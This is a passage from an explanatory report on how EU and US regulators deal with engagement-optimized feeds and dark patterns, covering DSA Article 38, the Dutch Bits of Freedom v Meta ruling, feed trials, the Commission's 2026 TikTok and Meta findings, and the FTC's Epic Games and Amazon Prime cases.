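Article 38 applies only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender systems*, requires all of these services to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling. The word "each" is important because one app may contain several recommender systems. Instagram, for instance, ranks its home feed, its Reels and the comments under a post.

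The DSA uses the definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That definition covers automated evaluation of a person's interests, behavior or location. Predicting from someone's viewing history that they will watch a cooking video is profiling. Showing posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, uses their list of accounts but predicts nothing about them. Other cases are harder to classify, such as choosing videos that resemble the one now playing, which uses what the person is doing at that moment but no stored record of their past.

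The article does not mention chronological order, and it sets no limit on what the alternative may be optimized for. A platform could keep the ranking formula and replace each personal prediction with an average over everyone who has seen the post:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times \frac{\text{viewers who reacted in way } i}{\text{all viewers}}$$

Facebook's 2018 formula gave 30 points for a significant comment and 1 for a like. If 2 percent of viewers leave such a comment on a disputed news story and 5 percent like it, the story scores 30 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.65. A family photo that draws such comments from 0.2 percent of viewers and likes from 30 percent scores 30 × 0.002 + 0.30 = 0.36, so the news story ranks above it in everyone's feed. This calculation needs no information about the person reading, so it would satisfy Article 38, but it still ranks for engagement, as the 2018 formula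 did. It would probably absorb people less than a personalized feed, since it cannot be tailored to each person's weaknesses. Article 38 therefore limits the data a ranking may use, and limits its objective only indirectly.

The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, advises platforms to present the feeds with and without profiling equally and not to nudge users towards the profiled one. It also advises them to stop collecting personal data for profiling while a user has the non-profiled feed on. Otherwise, a platform could keep building a user's profile during months in a chronological feed and use it when they switch back.

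Campaign groups argue that platforms fall well short of this. In April 2025 the German organization GFF (2025) complained that Meta made the feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram counter-intuitive to find and prevented users from making it their default. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, made a similar complaint about YouTube in March 2026. These complaints give only one side, but a Dutch court has examined the case against Meta.

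### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had joined the April 2025 complaint to the Irish regulator. It also asked Meta directly to respect users' choice of a chronological feed. After Meta refused and talks failed, the group went to the Amsterdam District Court (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters, because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October 2025.

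Meta offered a feed without profiling, but according to Bits of Freedom (2025), users had to find it behind a logo, and those who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The profiled feed returned when someone closed and reopened the app, or moved to another section and came back. The group said Meta designed it this way because it wants people in the feed where it can show the most ads based on their interests and behavior.

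Meta told the court that any order should lapse after the election, because the urgency would then be over. It also argued that the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026) points out in *Ineffective by design* that the two arguments together would have left no time for the order to take effect. According to Fabbri, Meta contested procedure throughout and never directly addressed whether its controls worked.

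On 2 October 2025, the court ruled that the reset breached Article 27(3) and was also a dark pattern under Article 25, the DSA's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces. It reasoned that users choose the feed without profiling deliberately, and that the platform may not treat them as having chosen to go back to profiling when they have only opened another part of the app. Making people choose again at every visit, the court said, "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". It also linked users' freedom to choose a ranking to their freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to an election.

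The court gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders for users in the Netherlands. Meta had to preserve a user's choice across sections and after the app was closed and reopened. It also had to make the alternative directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, on Facebook's home page, and in the Reels sections of both services. The court pointed to the comments section, where a user can click "For you" or "Latest", as a model of easy access. The penalty for failing to comply fully was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

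According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, Bits of Freedom also asked for on-screen labels such as "Profiled", pop-ups, and further disclosure of the ranking parameters, but the court declined to order these in a fast-track procedure. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) notes that the court also left undecided whether Meta could remove functions from the alternative feed. The ruling therefore made it easier to switch feeds but gave users no new information about what the default feed was optimized for.

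The group had sued because of the election, but the changes came after it. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta introduced the new design on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling and in half the minimum time it had told the court it would need. About 4 percent of users did not get the changes until at least mid-March, a delay Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

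Shortly before the appeal hearing in January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had breached the DSA. It still disputed the finding, but wanted to argue the point later in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), therefore deals mostly with urgency and the penalty. The court held that the matter remained urgent after the election because the claims aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information.

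The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days, and further delay would then have cost it nothing more under the order. The court considered this too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's finances, but it declined to set the maximum at the €100 million that Bits of Freedom wanted. It agreed with Meta that the alternative feed in Instagram's iPhone app was already accessible enough, because the small "v" beside the "For you" label is a familiar sign for a drop-down menu.

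Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Because Meta dropped its main objections, only the district court, in a preliminary ruling, has decided what Article 27(3) means for a feed that resets. Meta argues that the Commission and European regulators should decide such questions, not national courts. Fabbri considers this legally unsound but notes that the Commission has not officially interpreted the paragraph. Meta does have a practical point, since national courts could order different designs for the same app. For now the order protects only people in the Netherlands, although the same two articles apply throughout the EU.

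Checking compliance was difficult even though everything in dispute was visible on the screen. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing with help from users and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often compared different versions by showing them to different groups of users. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they could not tell whether it was an A/B test, a bug or a refusal to comply. By August 2026 Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta appeared to be following all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. An inspector checking a rule about ranking weights would face the same staged releases and test versions, and would also be unable to see the weights on a phone.

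### How many people choose the alternative

A right to switch feeds has little effect if hardly anyone uses it. Of the active American X users whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed in July 2023, 24 percent used the chronological feed and 76 percent the algorithmic default. The share who switched was far higher than on most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues describe, where at most a few percent of users used ranking controls. One likely reason is that X showed its two feeds as tabs, "For you" and "Following". Some long-standing users may also have preferred the chronological order they were used to, since Twitter introduced its feed algorithm only in 2016. The participants came from a paid survey panel and reported their own settings, so the figure may not hold for users in general.

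The share on Facebook or Instagram in the EU could be quite different. In August 2025, two years after the duty began, the Commission was still looking for such information. It invited bids for research on how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to one without profiling. The platforms have the records needed to answer this, and they could easily meet a duty to publish the share of users on each option. The Dutch order also makes it possible to measure the effect of good design, because Meta could compare use of the alternative in the Netherlands before and after January 2026, and with use in neighboring countries.

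### Trials of chronological feeds

Researchers have run large randomized trials on the effects of switching. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Some of that time went to competitors, and Fortune (2023) reports that use of TikTok, YouTube and other sites rose.

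People on the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The increase in untrustworthy content may mean that the default ranking demotes some of it, as Facebook's quality terms were designed to do. If so, a user who leaves the profiled feed loses this protection along with the engagement ranking. Yet after three months the researchers found no significant difference in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

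Gauthier and colleagues suspected that such a trial could miss an effect. If a feed algorithm changes people when they first use it and the change lasts, switching it off later won't reveal that change. They could test this on X without the company's help because some users were already on the chronological feed. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

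The results for X below are in standard deviations, and they include people who did not keep to their feed.

| Trial | Switch | Use of the service | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Default to chronological | Substantial fall in time and activity | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithmic to chronological | −0.06, not statistically significant | No significant change |
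| X, 2023 | Chronological to algorithmic | +0.14 | +0.12 towards conservative views |

The last row covers views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For instance, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how hostile they were to the other side, or their well-being.

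Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off to the accounts people follow. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not reduce the number who followed such accounts. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so a person who turns off the algorithm still sees posts from accounts they found through it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because the people who started on the chronological feed had rejected the default. Even so, the political effect of switching off was close to zero in a sample three times as large as the one that showed an effect of switching on.

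The evidence on how a chronological feed affects a company's revenue is more mixed than the Meta trial alone would suggest. On X, switching off the algorithm reduced engagement only slightly, and the drop may have been due to chance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used simulations to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed, which no platform trial has tested. Retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but they rose in about a third of the months studied. This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide, and it measures retweets rather than viewing time. Meta's users did spend much less time on the platform when given a chronological feed, so Meta has a clear financial reason to keep that option hard to find.

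The X results are also relevant to when platforms should offer the choice. Article 38 lets a platform start everyone on the profiled feed and leave them to find the alternative later, by which time they may already follow accounts that the algorithm suggested. Requiring platforms to ask new users to choose before showing them a first feed would avoid this problem. It would also keep most of them from ending up with a feed only because it was the default.

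## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta over addictive design

Article 38 of the DSA gives users a second feed but doesn't change the default one. To change the default, the European Commission relies on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Neither article mentions engagement or restricts optimization objectives, but in 2026 the Commission invoked these duties three times to argue that TikTok or Meta should change a recommender system. All three cases have only reached preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's provisional view and give the company a chance to defend itself.

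### How a duty to reduce risk reaches the ranking

Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk. The first three concern illegal content, fundamental rights, and elections and public security. The fourth includes harm to minors, public health and a person's "physical and mental well-being". For every risk, platforms must consider whether the design of their recommender systems contributes to it.

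Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Its list of possible measures includes testing and adapting recommender systems.

If a feed ranked by watch time keeps many teenagers awake, the platform must assess the harm to their well-being, including how its ranking contributes. A bedtime reminder that nearly everyone dismisses would not be an effective measure, so the platform would have to do more, which may mean changing the ranking. The test is based on effects, so the Commission does not have to prove that the company wanted to keep anyone awake. Ranking by watch time is itself lawful, and the platform could continue it if it found another way to protect teenagers' sleep.

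The Commission had already invoked the duty to assess risks in advance against TikTok Lite, a version of the app with a rewards programme. According to Slaughter and May's *TikTok's “Addictive Design” Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026), users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. In 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its addictive effect. TikTok then committed to withdrawing it permanently from the EU. The case was comparatively easy because the programme plainly rewarded people for engagement, and TikTok could drop it without changing its main feed. Because the case ended with a commitment by the company, it did not settle when a design becomes addictive.

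### TikTok's design, February 2026

The Commission opened a broader investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. The findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the constant supply of new videos "rewards" users and puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use.

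The Commission criticized TikTok's risk assessment mainly for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's protective measures too weak because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls.

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, and that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. These figures are good evidence of heavy use, but they don't separate the effect of the app's design from that of its popularity. A very popular app would have many users at midnight even without infinite scroll.

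The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Its announcement did not specify how the recommender should change. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

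### Instagram and Facebook, July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Meta, naming the same four features, in an investigation that began on 16 May 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta left infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations out of its risk assessment, and disregarded information about minors' use at night and about the risk that optimizing formats like Reels and Stories would encourage compulsive use. On this reading, Article 34 requires a company to examine how its tuning of a product affects its users.

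The Commission found that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta switches on for them by default. It thought that parental controls worked only for parents with enough technical expertise and patience, and that tips on a separate "safety centre" page did little.

The Commission suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The defaults could matter a great deal, because few people change them. The suggestion about the recommender comes closer to a rule about what the system is optimized for than anything in the February findings, but it includes no measure of how engagement-oriented a system is. Meta could, for example, cut the weight on predicted viewing time by a tenth and truthfully describe the result as less engagement-oriented.

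The findings impose no penalty by themselves, according to PPC Land. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a final decision could fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, estimates the maximum at about $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 turnover. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram draw minors into "rabbit holes", the subject of its November findings against TikTok.

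### TikTok's "rabbit holes", November 2026

A rabbit hole is a long run of similar videos that a feed serves because the user watched earlier ones. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced this effect in its "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can become harmful when repeated endlessly.

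The case concerns only how TikTok ranks videos. Officials told journalists they had deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They were concerned about chains of hundreds or thousands of such videos, though a single one may be harmless. They described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and one official said it was "addressing a business model".

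The Commission judged TikTok's existing tools against repetitive recommendations ineffective. Software that diversifies the feed did not reduce similar recommendations enough, and refreshing the feed helped only briefly. The "not interested" button stopped working after a while because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something, according to the Commission's press release as reported in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

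An invented example shows how a button can work as designed and still fail. Suppose a feed scores each video by the share of it that the person will probably watch, and subtracts 0.25 if they have pressed "not interested" on that subject:

| | Predicted share watched | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting video | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Football video | 0.55 | none | 0.55 |

The person has asked for fewer dieting videos, but one still ranks first. Watching it adds to the evidence that they will watch the next one. A deduction of more than 0.35 would put football first, but only for people who press the button. Removing viewing time from the score would change the feed for everyone, including people who can't stop watching and never use the controls.

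The Commission's examples of necessary changes were for TikTok to stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The first change is close to a rule about the ranking formula. It would not necessarily stop TikTok from using viewing time to decide which version of the feed to launch. TikTok might also turn to likes and comments, as Facebook did in 2018, and create a different problem.

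TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now answer the findings in writing before the Commission decides.

### TikTok's assessment of its own risks

The November findings concern a risk that TikTok had already described. In its 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees. It also accepts that recommender systems may contribute to extended use, and that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

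TikTok does not rate that risk separately. It rates repeated exposure together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, in a category called "Online Engagement Risks". TikTok rates the category's severity as Medium-High and its probability as Likely, which gives a risk of Medium-High before protective measures and Medium after them. An improvement in one of these risks could lower the rating for all of them, so a reader can't tell whether the measures reduced rabbit holes or only, say, dangerous challenges.

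TikTok's main protection is a set of "dispersion" models, which try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report does not say how many similar videos TikTok considers too many, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The strength of the protection depends largely on this unpublished threshold, and the description would fit a model that intervenes after three dieting videos or one that intervenes after thirty.

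TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits. Suppose someone's feed has 100 videos lined up, including 2 that break the rules and 40 permitted videos about dieting. TikTok could achieve a perfect removal rate by taking down the 2 and still show all 40 dieting videos. Isola also finds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether their feeds changed.

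A better measure would compare, with and without dispersion, how many of the next 50 videos share a theme with the one a person has just watched. TikTok has run an experiment that could provide this comparison. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, an internal review showed that TikTok had kept about 10 percent of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case is a reason to keep such control groups small and brief, especially for minors, but a company that has already run the experiment should have to report the result.

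### What the Commission can demand to see

Under Article 42 of the DSA, as published by the Council of the EU, a company may remove confidential information from the risk reports it publishes but must send the complete versions to the Commission. The Commission can also ask for the documents behind a risk assessment, which the company must keep for at least three years. It may therefore be able to see TikTok's repetition threshold, even though users can't.

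The table compares the Commission's main powers with the evidence it has said it used in the three cases.

| Power | Article | Use in the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain risk reports and their supporting documents | 34 and 42 | Cited risk reports and internal documents |
| Require an explanation of an algorithm's design, logic, functioning and testing | 40 | Not listed among the evidence |
| Request information from the company | 67 | Cited replies to multiple requests |
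| Inspect premises and demand explanations there | 69 | Not listed among the evidence |
| Order access to databases and algorithms, and order the company to retain documents | 72 | Not listed among the evidence |

"Testing" may be the most useful word in Article 40 for finding out what a system is optimized for. It could cover A/B tests, which could reveal a metric that the company uses to decide which changes to launch but that is not in the ranking formula.

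Article 40 also lets approved researchers use company data to study systemic risks, and lets a wider group use data that is already public on the platform. This outside check depends on the companies' cooperation. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached its duty to let researchers use public data.

For the rabbit-hole case, officials obtained internal documents and data and analyzed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." That is plausible for proving repetition, which investigators can count without seeing the algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

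Checking compliance with the suggested remedy would be harder. If TikTok agreed to stop using viewing time, it could still use closely related signals, such as whether a person finishes a video or swipes away within two seconds. An investigator who only watched the feed would struggle to tell which of these signals TikTok was using. The Commission would need to examine the ranking code and launch records, using the powers it has not mentioned so far.

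### When engagement becomes addiction

The DSA doesn't define addictive design. The term "addictive behaviour" appears only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which have no legal force of their own. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that platforms can't tell when high engagement becomes illegal until the Commission decides. It points out that the Commission's own 2024 review of consumer law found no specific EU provisions on addictive design and described the result as "legal uncertainty".

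The firm also asks whether the Commission can show that the named features cause harm rather than just occur alongside it, and whether milder measures would be enough. If only TikTok had to drop infinite scroll, rivals that kept it could attract the users the change was meant to protect.

In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Morgan considers action on compulsive design overdue but finds the Commission's legal basis shaky. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have foreseen its requirements. Article 35 lets the Commission publish guidelines on particular risks after public consultation, but it has issued none on addictive design. Morgan expects this to count heavily against the Commission in court.

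One of the two main replies is that platforms had some warning, at least about minors. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), point to guidelines on minors that the Commission issued in July 2025 under a different provision, Article 28. In them, the Commission tells platforms to turn autoplay off by default for minors and not to expose them to persuasive features "aimed predominantly at engagement", including endless scrolling. It also encourages platforms to protect adults in the same way. But the guidelines appeared more than a year after both investigations had begun, and encouragement is a weak basis for fining a company for failing to protect adults.

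In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Baranowska and Malgieri propose a definition that requires both "attention abuse", judged by time spent and the intensity of what people see and feel, and harm to at least one of autonomy, mental health or participation in social life. A person who happily spends three hours on carpentry videos would not meet the test, but someone who means to stop at eleven, keeps scrolling until one and is too tired for school might, even with far less total viewing. This approach needs no medical diagnosis of addiction, and it explains why a regulator should look at night-time use and at whether people stay longer than they intended. It sets no numerical thresholds, so a court would have to decide how many users must lose control, and for how long, before a design breaches the law.

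The objection is strongest against the findings on infinite scroll and autoplay, which are common features that the law doesn't name. It is weaker in the rabbit-hole case, because TikTok described the harm in its own report and can hardly call it unforeseeable. Investigators can also count repeated videos more easily than they can measure compulsion. Even there, the Commission has not published how much repetition it would accept.

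In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) wants much stronger action than Slaughter and May does but shares its complaint that the standards are unclear. Dittmer cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some with suicidal themes, in under an hour. The DSA relies on platforms' own risk reports and leaves the regulator to prove that they fall short. Dittmer wants the EU to set binding design standards and make companies prove they meet them.

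### The wait for a decision

The Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide the February case against TikTok in July 2027, the Meta case in December 2027 and the rabbit-hole case in April 2028. Appeals could add years. A feed can change many times in that period, so the Commission might rule on a design the company has already replaced.

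The November findings were the fifth set of preliminary findings in the TikTok investigation. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that TikTok has so far escaped far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could intervene now. Morgan thinks a negotiated outcome is more likely, in which a company offers changes that the Commission makes binding. The Commission closed the advertising transparency part of the TikTok investigation this way in December 2025.

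Money will influence what a company offers. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, while a redesign under the DSA has to cover only the EU, so the threat of a large fine could outweigh the advertising revenue lost there. But a fine is paid once, and a more absorbing feed brings in revenue every year. A company that expects a small fine several years from now has little financial reason to reduce viewing time today.

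## The US Federal Trade Commission's dark-pattern cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relies on older laws against misleading or harming customers. US federal law has no general duty like the Digital Services Act's requirement that the largest platforms reduce the risks of their own design. The FTC has mostly applied its laws to dark patterns that cost people money. It can also demand internal emails and test results, so its investigators sometimes learn what a company was trying to maximize.

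### Deception, unfairness and subscriptions

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

A practice can be unfair without any false statement. The test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, has three parts, and the FTC must prove all of them:

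1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

This test is based on effects, so the FTC need not prove that the company meant harm. Congress has been wary of letting the agency use it broadly. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board objected that the plan would turn the agency into a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the FTC's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

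The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 covers online offers, such as subscriptions, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as permission to charge them. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) lists its three requirements: the seller must disclose the material terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. ROSCA is a stronger threat than Section 5 because a company that knew or should have known it was breaking the law can owe civil penalties, whereas a first breach of Section 5 usually carries none.

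### Epic Games

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a video game in which players buy outfits and other items. In December 2022 the FTC alleged that the game's "counterintuitive, inconsistent, and confusing button configuration" led players to buy things by pressing a single button. Players could be charged while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Epic also let children run up charges without a parent's involvement.

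According to the FTC, Epic hid the refund button under the "Settings" tab. If players instead disputed a charge with their credit card company, Epic locked their accounts, which cut them off from other items they had paid for. Epic received more than a million complaints and concerns about accidental charges, some from its own employees, but continued the practice for over three years (National Law Review).

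Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and the FTC made the order final in March 2023. According to the law firm Venable (2022), the order requires Epic to obtain express consent before charging anyone, make canceling as simple as buying, and stop locking the accounts of people who dispute charges.

The facts fit the unfairness test well. Players lost money, they could not avoid purchases they did not know they were making, and a confirmation screen would have required only one more button press from willing buyers. The FTC could make this case without knowing what Epic's designers were measuring.

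### Signing up for Amazon Prime and leaving it

The case against Amazon revealed much more about a company's objectives. Prime is a subscription that includes free fast delivery and streaming video. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year and brought in $25 billion in annual fees.

Before shoppers could pay, Amazon showed them a page offering Prime. One version had a prominent orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a 30-day trial, after which Amazon charged a monthly fee until the customer cancelled. To decline, people had to click a less conspicuous blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping." The monthly price appeared in small print at the bottom of the page. Amazon enrolled people who pressed the orange button even if they then abandoned their purchase. On another page, Amazon preselected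 the delivery option that came with a Prime trial.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six on a computer, over four pages with 15 options, and at least eight on a phone. Amazon named the cancellation process "Iliad", the title of Homer's epic about the Trojan War. Clicking "End Membership" only started this process. Each page then offered ways to keep the membership, and the only button that ended it immediately was the last of five on the final page.

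Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents showing that cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced the process. Amazon told Vice that the FTC's claims were "false on the facts".

### What clearer pages would have cost

Amazon knew that some people joined by accident. In a survey of customers who had cancelled, some chose "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". A 2019 memorandum listed unknowing sign-ups as a "customer problem". That June, Russell Grandinetti, a senior executive, discussed the problem with colleagues and told staff to improve the sign-up pages, but only "while not hurting signups", according to the complaint, as quoted in Value Added Resource's *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices*.

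The FTC alleged that in December 2020 Amazon executives reversed changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups. According to an internal memorandum, Amazon decided against "clarifying" the sign-up pages because the business would suffer a "shock". The size of the expected shock is not public, because most of the figures in the court filing are redacted, as are eight consecutive paragraphs in the section on testing sign-up pages.

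The complaint describes objectives at several levels:

| Level | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Business goal | More Prime subscribers, who also spend more on shopping |
| Target of the Prime department | Number of subscribers |
| Condition for improving the sign-up pages | No loss of sign-ups |
| Measure for the cancellation process | Number of cancellations prevented |

Grandinetti's condition resembles the one Zuckerberg set in 2020, that a fix for misinformation must not materially lower Facebook's interaction metric. At both companies, staff could correct a known harm as long as doing so did not hurt the company's main metric.

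The measure in the last row shows how retention can fail as a proxy for value. Suppose 100 people press "End Membership" and 30 leave the process without cancelling. Amazon's measure counts all 30 as successes, whether they changed their minds or gave up trying to find the right button. The FTC found that some subscribers who entered Iliad without completing it used no Prime services in the next 30 days. The measure counted them as successes even though they were paying for a service they did not use.

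### The ruling and the settlement

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled against Amazon on part of the case. ROSCA requires a seller to disclose its terms before collecting billing information, and Amazon had collected the billing information first. The judge wrote that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on this point (Courthouse News). He left the jury to decide whether cancelling was simple enough. The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury had decided, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

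Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, the FTC announced. The refunds average about $43 a person, or nearly three months of Prime fees. The $2.5 billion total equals about five weeks of Prime's subscription revenue at the rate given in the complaint.

Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime, without wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must disclose all material terms before it takes billing details, and let people cancel through the same medium they used to join. The terms last a decade and require detailed record-keeping (National Law Review), and an independent monitor will check compliance (Digital Commerce 360 (2025)). Amazon said it only had to keep the sign-up and cancellation process it had already introduced (Ho, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

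These terms govern what customers see and how they consent. Amazon can still judge the Prime department by its number of subscribers.

### How the FTC saw the objective

Amazon launched Iliad in 2016. The FTC sent its first formal demand for information in March 2021 and a second in June 2022, sued in June 2023, and settled more than nine years after the launch. The investigation led Amazon to withdraw some of the disputed sign-up pages in 2022 and replace Iliad around April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit. But the FTC alleged that a new checkout page had many of the old problems, including misleading language. The Prime department's target had not changed, so its designers still had a reason to make joining easier than declining.

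The emails and surveys were mainly evidence of what people at Amazon knew, which the FTC needed to show to obtain civil penalties under ROSCA and to argue that individual executives were responsible. The breach that Judge Chun found was in the interface. An inspector could have discovered it by going through the checkout and noting when Amazon asked for a card number and when it disclosed the terms. If Amazon had disclosed the terms before asking for a card number, obtained clear consent and made cancelling simple, ROSCA would not have restricted its subscriber target.

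Future investigators may find fewer candid emails, because executives can move sensitive conversations to the telephone. After a program manager raised a concern in a widely copied email chain, Amazon vice president Cem Sibay replied that "it's not appropriate to have this conversation over email" and added that marking the messages "privileged and confidential" did little to help. Companies still have to record which result counts as a success when they run an A/B test, so a regulator trying to learn what a feed or an assistant is optimized for should ask for test records first.

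### The "click to cancel" rule

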